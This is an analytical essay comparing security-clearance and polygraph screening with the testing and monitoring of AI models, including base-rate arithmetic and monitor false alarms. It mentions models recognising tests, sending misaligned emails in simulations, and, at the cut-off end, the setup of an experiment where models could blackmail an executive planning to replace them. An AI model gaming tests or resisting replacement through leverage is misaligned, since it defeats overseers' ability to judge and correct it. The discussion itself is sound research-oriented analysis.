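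That is more comforting if the person refused can find other suitable work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* distinguishes a local disadvantage, which sets back one aspect of a person's wellbeing, from a global one, which leaves them worse off overall. The engineer could probably maintain a bank's network for similar pay, so her loss would be mostly local. A linguist trained for intelligence work may find no comparable job. Thomas Egan already worked at the submarine base when the Navy refused him a clearance, so the refusal took away his livelihood.

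Jorgensen's test handles these differences better because it is a matter of degree. She argues that harming someone on the basis of a forecast is reckless unless confidence in the forecast is high enough and resilient, meaning that few new facts would bring it below the threshold. The worse the harm, the more resilient the confidence must be. She is writing about police and courts, but this part of her argument doesn't depend on that setting. An agency that refused the engineer on her credit report alone would fail the test, since reading the hospital bills could overturn the forecast. Once an investigator has read the bills and checked for gambling, new information is less likely to change the estimate, even if the agency has established only that there is a small risk.

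The most important consideration, though, is that someone else may be harmed if the agency trusts the wrong person. An informant named in a classified file cannot check who reads it and never agreed to the risk that a stranger's debts create. The engineer at least knew the terms when she applied. The risk to the informant is a strong reason to refuse the engineer, but only if a lesser measure, such as giving her access to fewer files, would still leave the informant exposed.

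### A person as a bundle of risks

Critics reply that a forecast treats a person as an example of a type. Frederick Schauer, then at Harvard, answered this objection in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). According to *Generalizing Disability*, a review of the book, he thinks sorting people into classes is inevitable and can be desirable. Even evidence that looks direct depends on generalisation, since an employer who trusts a glowing reference relies on how such references have turned out before. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) quotes him on insurers, for whom generalising is "the stock in trade". Most drivers accept premiums based on what people like them have done.

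Scholes (2014), in *You Are Not Worth the Risk*, grants that treating people as "bundles of risk" is acceptable in insurance but finds it degrading in hiring. People who buy insurance knowingly trade their individuality for protection, and the industry could not work otherwise. Job applicants put their work forward for judgement, and work forms much of a person's identity. They also may not know which private facts will count against them. Scholes claims only that the practice gives reason for moral concern, not that it is wrong.

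Clearance applicants fall somewhere in between. They agree to the inquiry and can learn what counts from the guidelines ODNI publishes. But they are seeking a job, so the point about identity still applies. Screening also usually requires an agency to say yes or no, whereas an insurer can cover a risky driver at a higher premium.

Scholes describes three ways in which a group statistic can count against an applicant:

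- The group does worse on average, as some employers believe of smokers.
- The group does equally well on average but varies more, which puts off a cautious employer.
- The employer finds members of the group harder to judge, like the one who rejects every résumé from a foreign college she has never heard of.

Clearance decisions depend a good deal on how hard an applicant is to judge. An agency may turn down someone who spent ten years in a country where investigators cannot check records, even though it has no sign of any risk there. Judge Neomi Rao raised a similar worry about Claude when she called it a black box. In both cases the refusal reflects the limits of the inquiry, so the screener should try to improve the inquiry before counting the missing information against the applicant.

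Refusals can also produce the evidence for further refusals. Scholes describes British managers in West Africa who promoted African staff with their company's encouragement but expected little of them. The managers withdrew responsibilities from the new posts, so the staff had no chance to prove them wrong. Similarly, an applicant who never gets access to secrets can't build a record of keeping them, and the same is true of an AI model.

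The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who is less troubled by generalisation, proposed a definition of treating someone as an individual that many later writers argue against. He wrote that it means letting the treatment be "informed by all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available". The whole-person rule meets this standard, at least on paper, but the Dallas hotel company's cut-off score does not. Lippert-Rasmussen would not necessarily condemn the hotel company, since he denies that failing to treat people as individuals is always wrong.

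The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson thinks this definition misses what people resent. Munch and Knudsen's *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups* reports his objection that it reduces a particular way of mistreating someone to a general duty to be careful with evidence. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson compares the complaint about evidence to one made by the owner of a safe dog from a problematic breed. The owner wants a more accurate rule, whereas a person who objects to a stereotype wants respect for their individuality. Eidelson had argued in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) that such respect is compatible with generalising about the person. David Wasserman, an earlier writer in the same tradition, described the fault as ignoring a person's "capacity to diverge from his associates or from his past".

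Munch and Knudsen also find the autonomy account unsatisfactory, because a jailer who wrongfully locks someone up violates their autonomy without obviously overlooking their individuality. They propose that treating someone as an individual means attending to their agency, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions that lead them to act. Of the three accounts, this is the easiest to apply to screening. To attend to the engineer's intentions, an adjudicator has to ask why she borrowed and what she is doing about the debt, not just how much she owes.

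### Past acts, dispositions and groups

These objections are stronger against some predictions than others, depending largely on whether the screener relies on what an applicant has done, on a disposition the applicant has now, or on a group the applicant belongs to.

Refusal is easiest to defend when it rests on past acts. Egan's gun convictions were his own doing, so they pass Underwood's test of control, and Duff's presumption no longer protects him. But a conviction predicts trouble only if enough earlier people with convictions went on to cause it, so the prediction still depends on what other people did. Wasserman's complaint also covers a person's past as well as his associates. A man who has had no trouble with alcohol for three years can fairly object that a forecast based on his drinking years ignores what he has chosen since. ODNI's factors of recency and rehabilitation partly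 answer that objection. Refusal may add to the stigma he already carries, though the stigma at least concerns something he did.

A forecast based on a person's present disposition is often less personal than it looks. An integrity test scores one applicant, but the score is meaningful only because of how other people with similar answers behaved. In Jorgensen's account of this inference, if the subject has feature G and a share x of people with G also have feature F, one should be about x confident that the subject has F. Critics of such reasoning in court say that it makes it a "crime to belong to a reference class". People who fail an integrity test are also a reference class, even if nobody thinks of them as a group.

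The objection from choice is strongest here. An applicant who is tempted by easy money and always resists it has no disposition to steal, in the sense that matters to an employer, but may answer the questions much like someone who does. The stigma is also harder to justify, since the test can label someone dishonest who has never done anything dishonest.

Group membership is the least fair ground for refusal, at least when the applicant did not choose the group. Foreign relatives are a harder case because the same line on a form can support either an individual judgment or a blanket refusal. An adjudicator may worry that a foreign service could put pressure on a particular applicant by threatening the applicant's brother. But refusing everyone with family in that country ignores each applicant's ability to choose how to act. A blanket refusal also stigmatises relatives and neighbours who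 never applied.

Jorgensen would allow a predictor in criminal law only if people can deliberately control it, if its use is transparent, and if any unavoidable burden brings greater benefits to the people who bear it. Having a brother abroad fails the first condition, because the applicant cannot control it. It probably fails the third as well, since the refused applicant loses a job and gets no more protection from leaks than anyone else. An agency that adopted these conditions would have to give up most of the guideline on foreign influence, which would be a serious loss when the danger of coercion is real. Jorgensen does not ask agencies to do this, because her account covers only criminal law. Her condition on burdens still helps show that much of the guideline's burden falls on immigrants and their children.

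Screeners can disclose their predictors with less harm from gaming than they tend to fear. Jorgensen gives the example of the American law school admission test. Students who train for it become better at the reasoning law schools want, so it does no harm that everyone knows the test counts. Paying off debt to get a clearance likewise removes a motive to sell secrets, but learning the right answers to an integrity test does not.

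Training an AI model on the kind of scenario that testers use may make the model more trustworthy, or it may only teach the model to recognise the test.

The three kinds of evidence also exist for AI models, but the boundaries between them are different. Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set by training, so what one copy did is almost part of another copy's own record. Refusing a successor model because its predecessor lied resembles refusing a man because his brother lied, although if the two models were trained in nearly the same way, engineers have a better reason to expect similar behavior than kinship provides.

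### Which objections need a subject with interests

The owner of a safe dog can call a breed ban inaccurate without claiming that it insults the dog, and a developer can make the same complaint about a test that rejects a safe model. The charge that the test degrades the model depends on whether the model has interests, because disrespect, on Eidelson's account as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, means failing to give someone's interests their proper weight. Stigma also requires someone whose life it can spoil, though a developer's reputation may suffer along with its model's.

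It is harder to say whether the objection from choice applies to AI systems, because it depends on agency. Munch and Knudsen count some groups of people as agents because these groups have functional equivalents of beliefs, desires and intentions. An AI system that plans and acts might count as an agent for similar reasons, even if it feels nothing. But it is hard to see how a screener could wrong an agent to which nothing matters, so agency alone probably doesn't give a model grounds for complaint.

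People disagree about whether AI systems have interests. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on being alive. If so, making software more capable would not bring it closer to being conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote in *We Must Build AI for People; Not to Be a Person* (2025) that there is no evidence that today's models are conscious. He mainly fears that systems that only seem conscious will lead people to campaign for AI rights. He called the study of model welfare premature and dangerous.

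Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini defend nearly the opposite view in *AI Wellbeing* (2025). They argue that several leading theories of mind and wellbeing together imply that some existing AI systems have wellbeing, perhaps even if they aren't conscious. One such theory holds that someone's life goes better when their desires are satisfied. If that theory applies to AI models, refusing access to a model that wants to finish its task harms it in that respect, as refusal harms the engineer. The harm looks small, and developers shape their models' desires in a way that no agency shapes an applicant's ambitions.

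Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argue in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025) that AI safety relies on versions of constraint, surveillance and deception, all of which would raise ethical questions if used on humans or animals. They conclude that the tension between safety and welfare is moderately strong. Refusing access is a form of constraint, and staged tests often involve deception, so a screener who took their worry seriously might regret the testing more than the refusal.

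Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, and it looks for measures with little downside in case they do. In 2025 it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, and it committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A developer that stores a rejected model can reverse a mistaken refusal later, much as an agency can clear an applicant on a second attempt. Granting the model access as a precaution would have a greater downside, because other people would bear the risk.

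Suleyman's objection is weak against storage, which doesn't require anyone to believe anything about a model's inner life. It is stronger against precautions that encourage users to see the model as a victim, since those could have the social effects he fears whether or not the model feels anything.

### Who pays for a mistaken refusal of an AI system

Even if AI systems have no interests, wrongly refusing one can harm its developer and the people it would have served. Suppose a hospital wants a model to search its patient-record software for security flaws, but a test wrongly marks the model as untrustworthy and the hospital turns it down. The hospital's two overworked engineers keep searching by hand, and thieves later steal patients' records through a flaw that the model would have found. The developer loses the contract, and perhaps others if the refusal becomes public, as Anthropic feared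 when the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk.

Those patients will probably never learn that the refusal harmed them. If the hospital had accepted a model that then leaked their records, they would know whom to blame. Officials who answer only for visible failures therefore have a reason to refuse too often. The same is true when they screen people, but a refused person knows about the loss and can protest. A model without interests has nothing to protest about, so the developer has to argue its case, and people will suspect the developer of being motivated by revenue.

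The harm from wrongly refusing a model depends on what else is available. If another model that is nearly as good passes the test, the patients lose little. Hiring a second engineer, however, doesn't undo the harm to the career of one who was wrongly refused. When no other model can substitute, a mistaken refusal can do far more harm than damaging one career, particularly if a developer or government withholds the model from everyone.

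The best argument for refusal is also weaker when refusal injures no applicant. With a person, the agency weighs the engineer's loss against the danger to an informant who never agreed to it, and the informant's claim plausibly comes first. With a model, wrongly granting access and wrongly refusing it both harm third parties. A patient whose records are leaked by an untrustworthy model has much the same claim to protection as one whose records leak because the hospital refused a trustworthy model. The hospital has to compare how likely and how severe each harm is, and it cannot justify refusal just by saying that caution protects the innocent.

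It also matters which patients are made worse off. If a screening rule passes only one expensive model, rich hospitals will buy it and poor ones will go without. Patients at the poor hospitals could then apply Jorgensen's principle from criminal law and ask for the rule to be justified to each of them, not only to patients on average.

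## Why accurate tests make many errors when betrayal is rare

Before a hospital rejects an AI model for failing a test, or an agency rejects an employee for the same reason, it needs to know how likely those who fail are to be dangerous. That likelihood depends on both the test's accuracy and the base rate, which is the share of those tested who are dangerous. When the base rate is tiny, most of those who fail even a good test are trustworthy.

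### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical test of 10,000 national laboratory employees, 10 of them spies. According to the report, the test is more accurate than any polygraph is likely to be in real use. It catches 80 per cent of the spies, so 8 fail and 2 pass. It also fails 16 per cent of the 9,990 loyal employees, or 1,598 people, so only 8 of the 1,606 people who fail are spies.

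An employee who fails therefore has about a one in 200 chance of being a spy. This is the test's predictive value, the share of spies among employees who fail, and it is what the agency wants to know. Someone who knows only the test's sensitivity, the share of spies who fail, might guess 80 per cent instead.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the predictive value of any test. Multiply the base rate by the sensitivity to get the share of all employees who are spies and fail. Multiply the share who are loyal by the false-positive rate, here 16 per cent, to get the share who are loyal and fail. The predictive value is the share who are spies and fail, divided by the share who fail for either reason. With b for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate:

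predictive value = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

In the example this is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), or about 0.005.

The theorem is simpler when written in odds. The odds that someone who fails is a spy equal the odds before the test multiplied by s/f, the likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is 0.80/0.16, or 5, so a failure moves the odds from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 200. A failure is evidence of spying, but the chance that the person is a spy is still small because it was so small before the test.

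In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) uses the same formula to work out how good a test must be. For a failed result to be right half the time, the likelihood ratio must be at least 99 at a base rate of 1 per cent, and at least 999 at a base rate of one in 1,000. Pollanen estimates that the tools American courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial have likelihood ratios between 2 and 6. Rescaling a tool's scores to match observed frequencies doesn't help, because the tool still ranks people in the same order.

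The false-positive rate can also differ between groups. In Pollanen's model, police watch one group more closely, so its harmless members are arrested more often and a screening tool that counts arrests fails more of them. Failing the screen is therefore weaker evidence against a member of that group, even if both groups offend equally often. Clearance applicants must report even expunged arrests, so an adjudicator who only counted arrests would also fail more harmless applicants from a closely policed group.

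### Choosing the threshold

The test produces a score, and someone has to decide which scores count as failing. The National Research Council calls a threshold that fails many people "suspicious" and one that fails few "friendly". With a friendly threshold, the same imaginary test fails only 41 employees, 39 loyal and 2 spies. About 5 per cent of those who fail are spies, compared with 0.5 per cent under the suspicious threshold, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

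The percentage of correct results is a poor guide to this choice. It rises from 84 per cent at the suspicious threshold to 99.5 per cent at the friendly one, even though that threshold misses far more spies. An official who declared everyone loyal without testing them would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

The council therefore uses an accuracy index, A, that does not depend on the threshold. A is the area under a curve that plots the share of deceptive people who fail against the share of truthful people who fail, as the threshold moves from the most lenient setting to the harshest. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive person scores as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The imaginary test has an index of 0.90 at both thresholds, compared with a median of 0.86 for polygraphs in laboratory studies. Agencies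 can use the index to compare tests, but not to work out how many loyal people a test will fail.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. An agency that refused everyone who failed at the suspicious threshold would turn away about 200 loyal people for every spy. That could be worthwhile if one spy does more harm than 200 mistaken refusals. The law lets agencies make that judgement, because Justice Blackmun left this "margin of error" to them in *Egan*.

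The National Research Council agreed that, in theory, the best threshold minimises the total harm from errors. But it saw no scientific way to weigh, for example, lower morale in a laboratory against a slightly better chance of catching a spy. It also pointed out that mistaken refusals can damage security, because agencies lose people whose skills they need. On balance, it judged the polygraph too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees.

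### When half the suspects are guilty

The same imaginary test does much better in a criminal inquiry. Suppose that 10,000 suspects take it and half of them are guilty. The National Research Council gives these counts:

| Who takes the test | Share of guilty the test catches | Guilty who fail | Innocent who fail | Guilty who pass | Share of failures that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies | 80% | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
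| 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies | 20% | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |
| 10,000 suspects, 5,000 of them guilty | 80% | 4,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 suspects, 5,000 of them guilty | 20% | 1,000 | 19 | 4,000 | 98% |

The difference can also be expressed as the false positive index, the number of innocent people who fail for each guilty person who fails. The index is about 200 for the employees at the suspicious threshold and 0.2 for the suspects. The predictive value equals 1/(1 + index), so the two measures carry the same information, but the index shows more clearly how many innocent people are wrongly failed.

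Testing a group with a higher share of guilty people lowers the false positive index much more than improving the test does. *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the council's book, gives the index for tests that catch 80 per cent of the guilty, using a slightly higher false-positive rate than the table above. At a base rate of one in 1,000, raising the accuracy index from 0.60, little better than guessing, to 0.90 cuts the false positive index from 741 to 208. With the better test, raising the base rate to one in two cuts it to 0.21.

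In these examples, the index varies much more with the base rate than with the quality of the test. The index equals (1 − b)/b × f/s. The base-rate factor, (1 − b)/b, is 999 in one case and 1 in the other, while the test-quality factor, f/s, ranges only from about 0.2 to 0.75 in the appendix's examples.

However, a much lower false-positive rate can make up for a low base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a defence that stops 90 per cent of deceptive attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1 per cent of honest interactions. If attacks make up 1 per cent of interactions, 47.6 per cent of its interventions are right. That share falls to 8.3 per cent if attacks make up 0.1 per cent of interactions, and to 0.9 per cent if they make up 0.01 per cent. If the defence wrongly intervened in only 0.1 per cent of honest interactions, 47.4 per cent of its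 interventions would be right even with attacks at 0.1 per cent.

The base rate of guilt is high among suspects because investigators already have other evidence against them. This gives the Employee Polygraph Protection Act a statistical rationale, whether or not Congress intended it. The Act lets a store test an employee it reasonably suspects of a theft but not a job applicant, who is less likely to be a thief.

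The base rate also depends on what the screener is looking for. The National Research Council reports that 85 of the first 2,000 people screened in an Energy Department programme reacted strongly to the test, and officials cleared all of them after they admitted minor security lapses. If the test was meant to find spies, all 85 were false positives. Some officials instead counted them as successes because they considered any lapse a legitimate target. But the council had often heard that almost everyone with a clearance has committed some lapse, so by that standard the test probably missed lapses by a great many of the people who passed.

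Agencies can raise the base rate among the people they test by testing in stages. Suppose the 1,606 employees who failed take a second test that is equally accurate and whose errors are unrelated to the first test's. About 6 spies and 256 loyal employees fail again, so an employee who has failed twice has a 2.4 per cent chance of being a spy. Doctors use the same logic when they order a biopsy after a suspicious mammogram. A second polygraph would probably help less, since whatever made an honest person nervous the first time may do so again, and the National Research Council did not know of a more accurate test that could replace the polygraph. The remaining option is a detailed investigation, like the one in which an investigator reads the network engineer's hospital bills. The council recommended using the polygraph only to trigger this kind of investigation.

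Passing a polygraph adds little assurance when spies are rare. An employee who passes at the suspicious threshold has about a 1 in 4,200 chance of being a spy, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test. At the friendly threshold, the chance is about 1 in 1,240. The council nevertheless found that officials widely believed passing a polygraph clears a person, and it warned them not to relax other precautions when someone passes.

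### The arithmetic for AI models

Nobody knows what share of new AI models has a dangerous disposition, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that one model in five would sabotage its user's work in some circumstances, and that a test has the same sensitivity as the council's, 80 per cent, and the same false positive rate, 16 per cent. Out of 1,000 models, 160 of the 200 dangerous ones fail, and so do 128 of the 800 safe ones. Dangerous models therefore make up about 56 per cent of the 288 that fail and 5.6 per cent (40) of the 712 that pass.

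If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, about 0.5 per cent of the models that failed the test would be dangerous, as would about 0.024 per cent of those that passed. So the polygraph's record of false alarms is a good argument against a test of AI models only if dangerous models are about as rare as spies. If they are common, a failure is fairly good evidence of danger, and the hospital should worry more about models that pass, because a 5.6 per cent chance of sabotage is a lot to accept for access to patients' records.

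Developers cannot estimate this base rate the way a retailer might estimate the rate of theft among its staff. There have been too few frontier models for anyone to observe a rate of one in 1,000, and models from one developer resemble one another too closely to count as separate cases.

The base rate also depends on what counts as a case. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI models ran competing businesses in simulated markets and emailed one another. An AI judge classed 12.6 per cent of 2,583 emails as misaligned. At least one such email appeared in 59 of the 79 agent-runs (one model operating one business in one simulation) and in all 20 simulations. The base rate is therefore 13 per cent when screening emails, 75 per cent when screening agent-runs, and 100 per cent when screening whole simulations.

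A model with a dangerous disposition may also act on it very rarely. Suppose that 10 runs in 10 million are harmful, and that a monitor catches 99 per cent of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. It catches about 10 harmful runs and raises about 10,000 false alarms, or roughly 1,000 for each harmful run caught. The monitor has a likelihood ratio of 990, compared with 5 for the council's hypothetical lie detector, but its false positive index is still five times as high.

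Monitors in published tests make more mistakes than that. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gave language models the innocent-looking opening steps of a task, asked whether it would end in an unethical act, and calculated how the models would do if 8 per cent of tasks ended that way. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31 per cent of the bad tasks. Gemma3-27B, a smaller model from Google, missed only 14 per cent, but just 35 per cent of its flags were right. The paper's targets were to miss no more than 25 per cent of bad tasks and to have at least 70 per cent of flags right, and none of the seven models it reported on met both. Stronger models have appeared since. The 8 per cent figure comes from estimates of how many user requests are malicious, and the paper acknowledges that models may misbehave at a different rate.

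A high false positive index is easier to tolerate in a monitor than in a clearance decision, because a false alarm about one run may take only a few minutes to resolve. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses a suspicious session and alerts the user, who can let the model continue if nothing is wrong. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and then tuned it to interrupt less often. A user who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may dismiss a true one too. One remedy, which *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends for fraud, is to check only when a lot is at stake. For an AI agent, that could mean checking when it asks for a password or sends data out of the network, because harmful acts should make up a larger share of the actions checked at those points.

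### Ten thousand copies of one model

Among the council's 10,000 employees, one person's loyalty is only weak evidence about another's, whereas 10,000 copies of a model share the same weights and therefore the same disposition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that few companies can afford to train the most capable models. Many organisations may therefore end up with copies of the same few. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a fault in a model can then spread to every application that depends on it.

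Suppose that 10,000 people and 10,000 copies of one model have all passed the test with 80 per cent sensitivity, and that the base rate is one in 1,000 for both people and models. Each person has a 0.024 per cent chance of being a spy, so the group contains 2.4 spies on average. There is about a nine in ten chance that it contains at least one, but practically no chance that it contains a hundred. The average number of dangerous copies is also 2.4, but either all of them are dangerous or none is, and the chance that all are is 0.024 per cent. With a base rate of one in five, that chance rises to 5.6 per cent.

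An organisation can plan for two or three spies among thousands of honest colleagues, for example by requiring two people to approve any sensitive action. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy and the spies act independently, the chance that both approvers are spies is one in a million. If a model has the same one-in-1,000 chance of having a dangerous disposition and one copy approves another's work, the chance that both copies are dangerous is still one in 1,000. Using another developer's model as the second approver should help, though perhaps less than one would hope. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

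Copies with the same disposition will not necessarily all misbehave at once, because they work with different instructions, data and tools. Chance also matters. When OpenAI replayed sessions in which a model had misbehaved, it cautioned that the model would not necessarily do the same thing again. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the outputs of parallel copies "need not be independent". The risk that many copies will misbehave together is greatest when the circumstances that trigger the behaviour are common, since they will then arise in many organisations at about the same time.

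A mistaken refusal of an AI model also applies to every copy of it. If one agency wrongly refuses the network engineer, another may still accept her. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes how, when every employer or bank judges applicants with the same model, the same person can be turned down everywhere, and applying elsewhere helps much less than it would if the errors were independent. A safe AI model is in a similar position if every hospital relies on the same safety test.

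Because copies of a model share a disposition, evidence about one copy is also evidence about the others. Testers can also run the same model thousands of times, which averages out random errors but not the error caused by a model recognising the test every time, if it does so. Even thousands of runs may be too few to reveal rare behaviour. If one run in a million is harmful, a tester who watches 10,000 realistic runs has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one.

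## Laboratory experiments on detecting deception in people and AI models

An agency must know how often a lie detector errs to work out how many loyal people will fail the test. Nearly all the published error rates come from mock-crime experiments, in which researchers tell some volunteers to steal something and then test whether an examiner can identify them. Researchers now run comparable experiments on AI models.

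### A mock theft in Krakow

In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues (2026) staged a mock crime with 39 people, mostly students and staff at a university in Krakow. Each volunteer picked one of two sealed envelopes. Twenty found instructions to take a key from a lecturer's jacket, enter the lecturer's office, log in to the lecturer's email and copy exam questions. The other 19 waited 15 minutes and learned nothing about the theft. Everyone then tried to convince a professional polygraph examiner that they were innocent.

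The examiner used a concealed information test, which checks whether a person recognises details that only the culprit would know. For example, the examinee sees the lecturer's face among several strangers' faces. The thief's skin conductance should rise most at the lecturer's face, but an innocent person has no reason to react more to one face than another. In CREST's *The Polygraph*, a debate about lie detection, a critic of other polygraph tests calls this one "brilliant" because it protects the innocent. With six options per question, an innocent person has a one in six chance of reacting most to the right answer, and less than a 5 per cent chance of doing so twice in a row.

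A second examiner, who had not been in the room and did not know who had stolen anything, scored the charts. The scores were right for 15 of 17 thieves and 15 of 17 innocent people, or 88 per cent. These figures exclude five volunteers whose recordings the researchers discarded after seeing signs that some people had tried to distort their readings. Two of those five were innocent, so such signs do not prove guilt.

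A screener has to decide about everyone. If the five discarded recordings count as failures, the polygraph was right about 30 of 39 people, or 77 per cent. The sample was also small, so two false positives among 17 innocent people are compatible with a true false-positive rate from about 1 to 36 per cent.

Celniak and colleagues were mainly interested in a rival method that tracks where people look. Their best classifier identified 18 of the 20 thieves with no false positives. But two other classifiers trained on the same eye movements were right only 64 and 74 per cent of the time, and the researchers tuned all three on the same 39 people, so the best one will probably be less accurate on new people.

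### What the National Research Council made of the polygraph studies

The National Research Council found 194 separate studies of polygraph accuracy but could use only 57. It required, among other things, that a study include both guilty and innocent people, that researchers establish the truth independently of the test, and that the people scoring the charts not know who was guilty. Few of the 57 were good enough to win funding from the main American science agencies.

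The laboratory studies covered 3,099 examinations, with a median of 48 people per dataset. Their median accuracy index was 0.86, where guessing would give 0.5, and the middle half of the values ran from 0.81 to 0.91. Among studies whose threshold failed roughly 10 per cent of truthful people, the tests caught between 43 and 100 per cent of liars. Seven field studies of real criminal cases had a median index of 0.89.

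The polygraph does considerably better than guessing, at least with people who have not learned to beat it. The National Research Council thought all these figures overstated the polygraph's accuracy in real investigations, but it could not say by how much.

Part of its reasoning came from medicine, where a new diagnostic test usually performs worse in ordinary clinics than in its first trials, because developers try it on clear-cut cases with well-kept equipment and expert staff. Mock-crime experiments have the same advantages. The volunteers know exactly what they are hiding, the examiner tests them soon afterwards, and nobody's job is at risk. Higher stakes might help the examiner by giving liars more to fear, but an honest person who dreads a false accusation may also react strongly.

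Field studies have real stakes but often lack a reliable way to establish who lied. Many rely on confessions, and examiners press for a confession only when they think the person has failed. Ruscio (2005), in *Exploring Controversies in the Art and Science of Polygraph Testing*, describes one such study from 1989, of 552 criminal suspects. Examiners judged 239 of them deceptive and pressed them to confess, and 104 did. Other people's confessions later cleared 3 of the 239, along with 18 of the suspects who had passed. The study counted three errors and reported 99.4 per cent accuracy. But confessions had established the truth for only 125 suspects, and the calculation treated the other 427 verdicts as correct. Ruscio argues that a coin toss might have scored as well, since many of the guilty suspects who "failed" the toss would also have confessed.

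According to the National Research Council, people can deliberately alter every response that a polygraph measures, and in some laboratory experiments liars have escaped detection this way. The council found no good evidence on whether examiners looking for such attempts would notice them. This is a bigger concern for an agency looking for spies than for a shop looking for a thief, because foreign intelligence services have the means and motive to train their agents to beat the test.

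### Why mock crimes say little about screening

In an investigation, the examiner can ask whether the suspect took the exam paper, but a screening examiner has no particular act in mind and has to ask broader questions, such as "Have you ever given classified information to an unauthorised person?" An engineer who once said slightly too much to a colleague may not know whether the truthful answer is yes. If she says no and worries about it, she may appear to be lying. The concealed information test would avoid this problem, but it requires a known crime with details that a guilty person would recognise, so screeners cannot use it when they have no specific crime to ask about.

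Four of the 57 studies simulated screening by staging an incident and then asking general questions. In the most favourable one, a Defense Department test for espionage and sabotage caught about 85 per cent of the liars and failed about 22 per cent of the truthful. The National Research Council thought even these results overstated the test's accuracy, because examiners could question truthful people who failed and remove them from the study if they found an innocent explanation, while nobody looked for reasons to remove liars who failed.

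In several of these simulations, examiners could tell that someone was lying but not which question the person had lied about. That undermines the usual remedy of following up on the question that produced the reaction. A spy who reacts to a question about foreign contacts might satisfy the examiner by admitting to an unreported holiday friendship, even though the real offence has nothing to do with foreign contacts.

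The National Research Council found only one study of real screening, covering 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. The study reported an accuracy index of 0.81 but fell short of the council's minimum standards. The questions were about convictions, bankruptcy and recent marijuana use, which have little in common with selling secrets. Screening applicants also rests on the assumption that people who lie about something like past drug use are more likely to leak, and the council found no plausible theory or data to support this.

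### Three examiners and a camera nobody stole

In 1986 the American television programme *60 Minutes* asked three polygraph firms, separately, to investigate the theft of a camera from a photography magazine. Nobody had stolen anything. The programme told each examiner that one of the office's four employees must have done it, and hinted at a different employee each time. According to a summary by the psychologist Gershon Ben-Shakhar, quoted by Ruscio, every examiner judged the employee hinted at to be deceptive, cleared the other three, and was completely confident. If the examiners had picked at random, all three would have matched the hints about one time in 64.

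A television demonstration with three examiners cannot show how often examiners' expectations bias their results, and the controlled evidence is thin and mixed. One experiment cited by the National Research Council found that expectations changed how examiners scored previously inconclusive charts, but not charts with a clear result. Another found no effect in 28 examinations. The bias may therefore matter most in doubtful cases, where an agency would most want an objective result. Blind scoring, as in Krakow, prevents the second examiner's expectations from affecting the score, but it can't undo the effect of a suspicious examiner on a nervous employee.

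The examiners also wrongly believed that one of the four employees was guilty, so even a perfectly fair ranking would have led them to blame an innocent person.

### The polygraph researchers' defence

Polygraph researchers dispute much of this. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, pooled 138 datasets, 59 of them too recent for the National Research Council's review. They put the accuracy index at 0.91, counting inconclusive results against the test. On average the test caught 88 per cent of liars and cleared 84 per cent of truthful people, but they cautioned that these two averages are unreliable because the studies used too many different scoring rules.

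They found that accuracy rose with the examinee's motivation and was higher in the field than in the laboratory. If that is right, mock-crime experiments understate the polygraph's accuracy, and the council was wrong to say they overstate it.

On this evidence, the council's argument is stronger. When Honts and colleagues analyzed the experiments alone, motivation made no statistically significant difference. The apparent benefit of high stakes therefore comes from comparing experiments with field studies, where confessions can inflate accuracy. Honts and colleagues acknowledge that the field research has limitations.

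Even if these figures are accurate, they do not justify screening. They exclude broad pre-employment tests, so the averages describe investigations of specific incidents. A test that catches 88 per cent of liars but fails 16 per cent of truthful people is also barely better than the hypothetical test that failed 200 loyal employees for every spy.

### Sixteen AI models and a reason to blackmail

AI models have no physiological responses to measure, so researchers usually give them an opportunity to misbehave and watch what they do. In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. Each model could read everyone's messages and send its own without approval. It learned from the messages that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and planned to replace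 the model that afternoon. The researchers had also told it to promote American interests, a goal the company was about to abandon.

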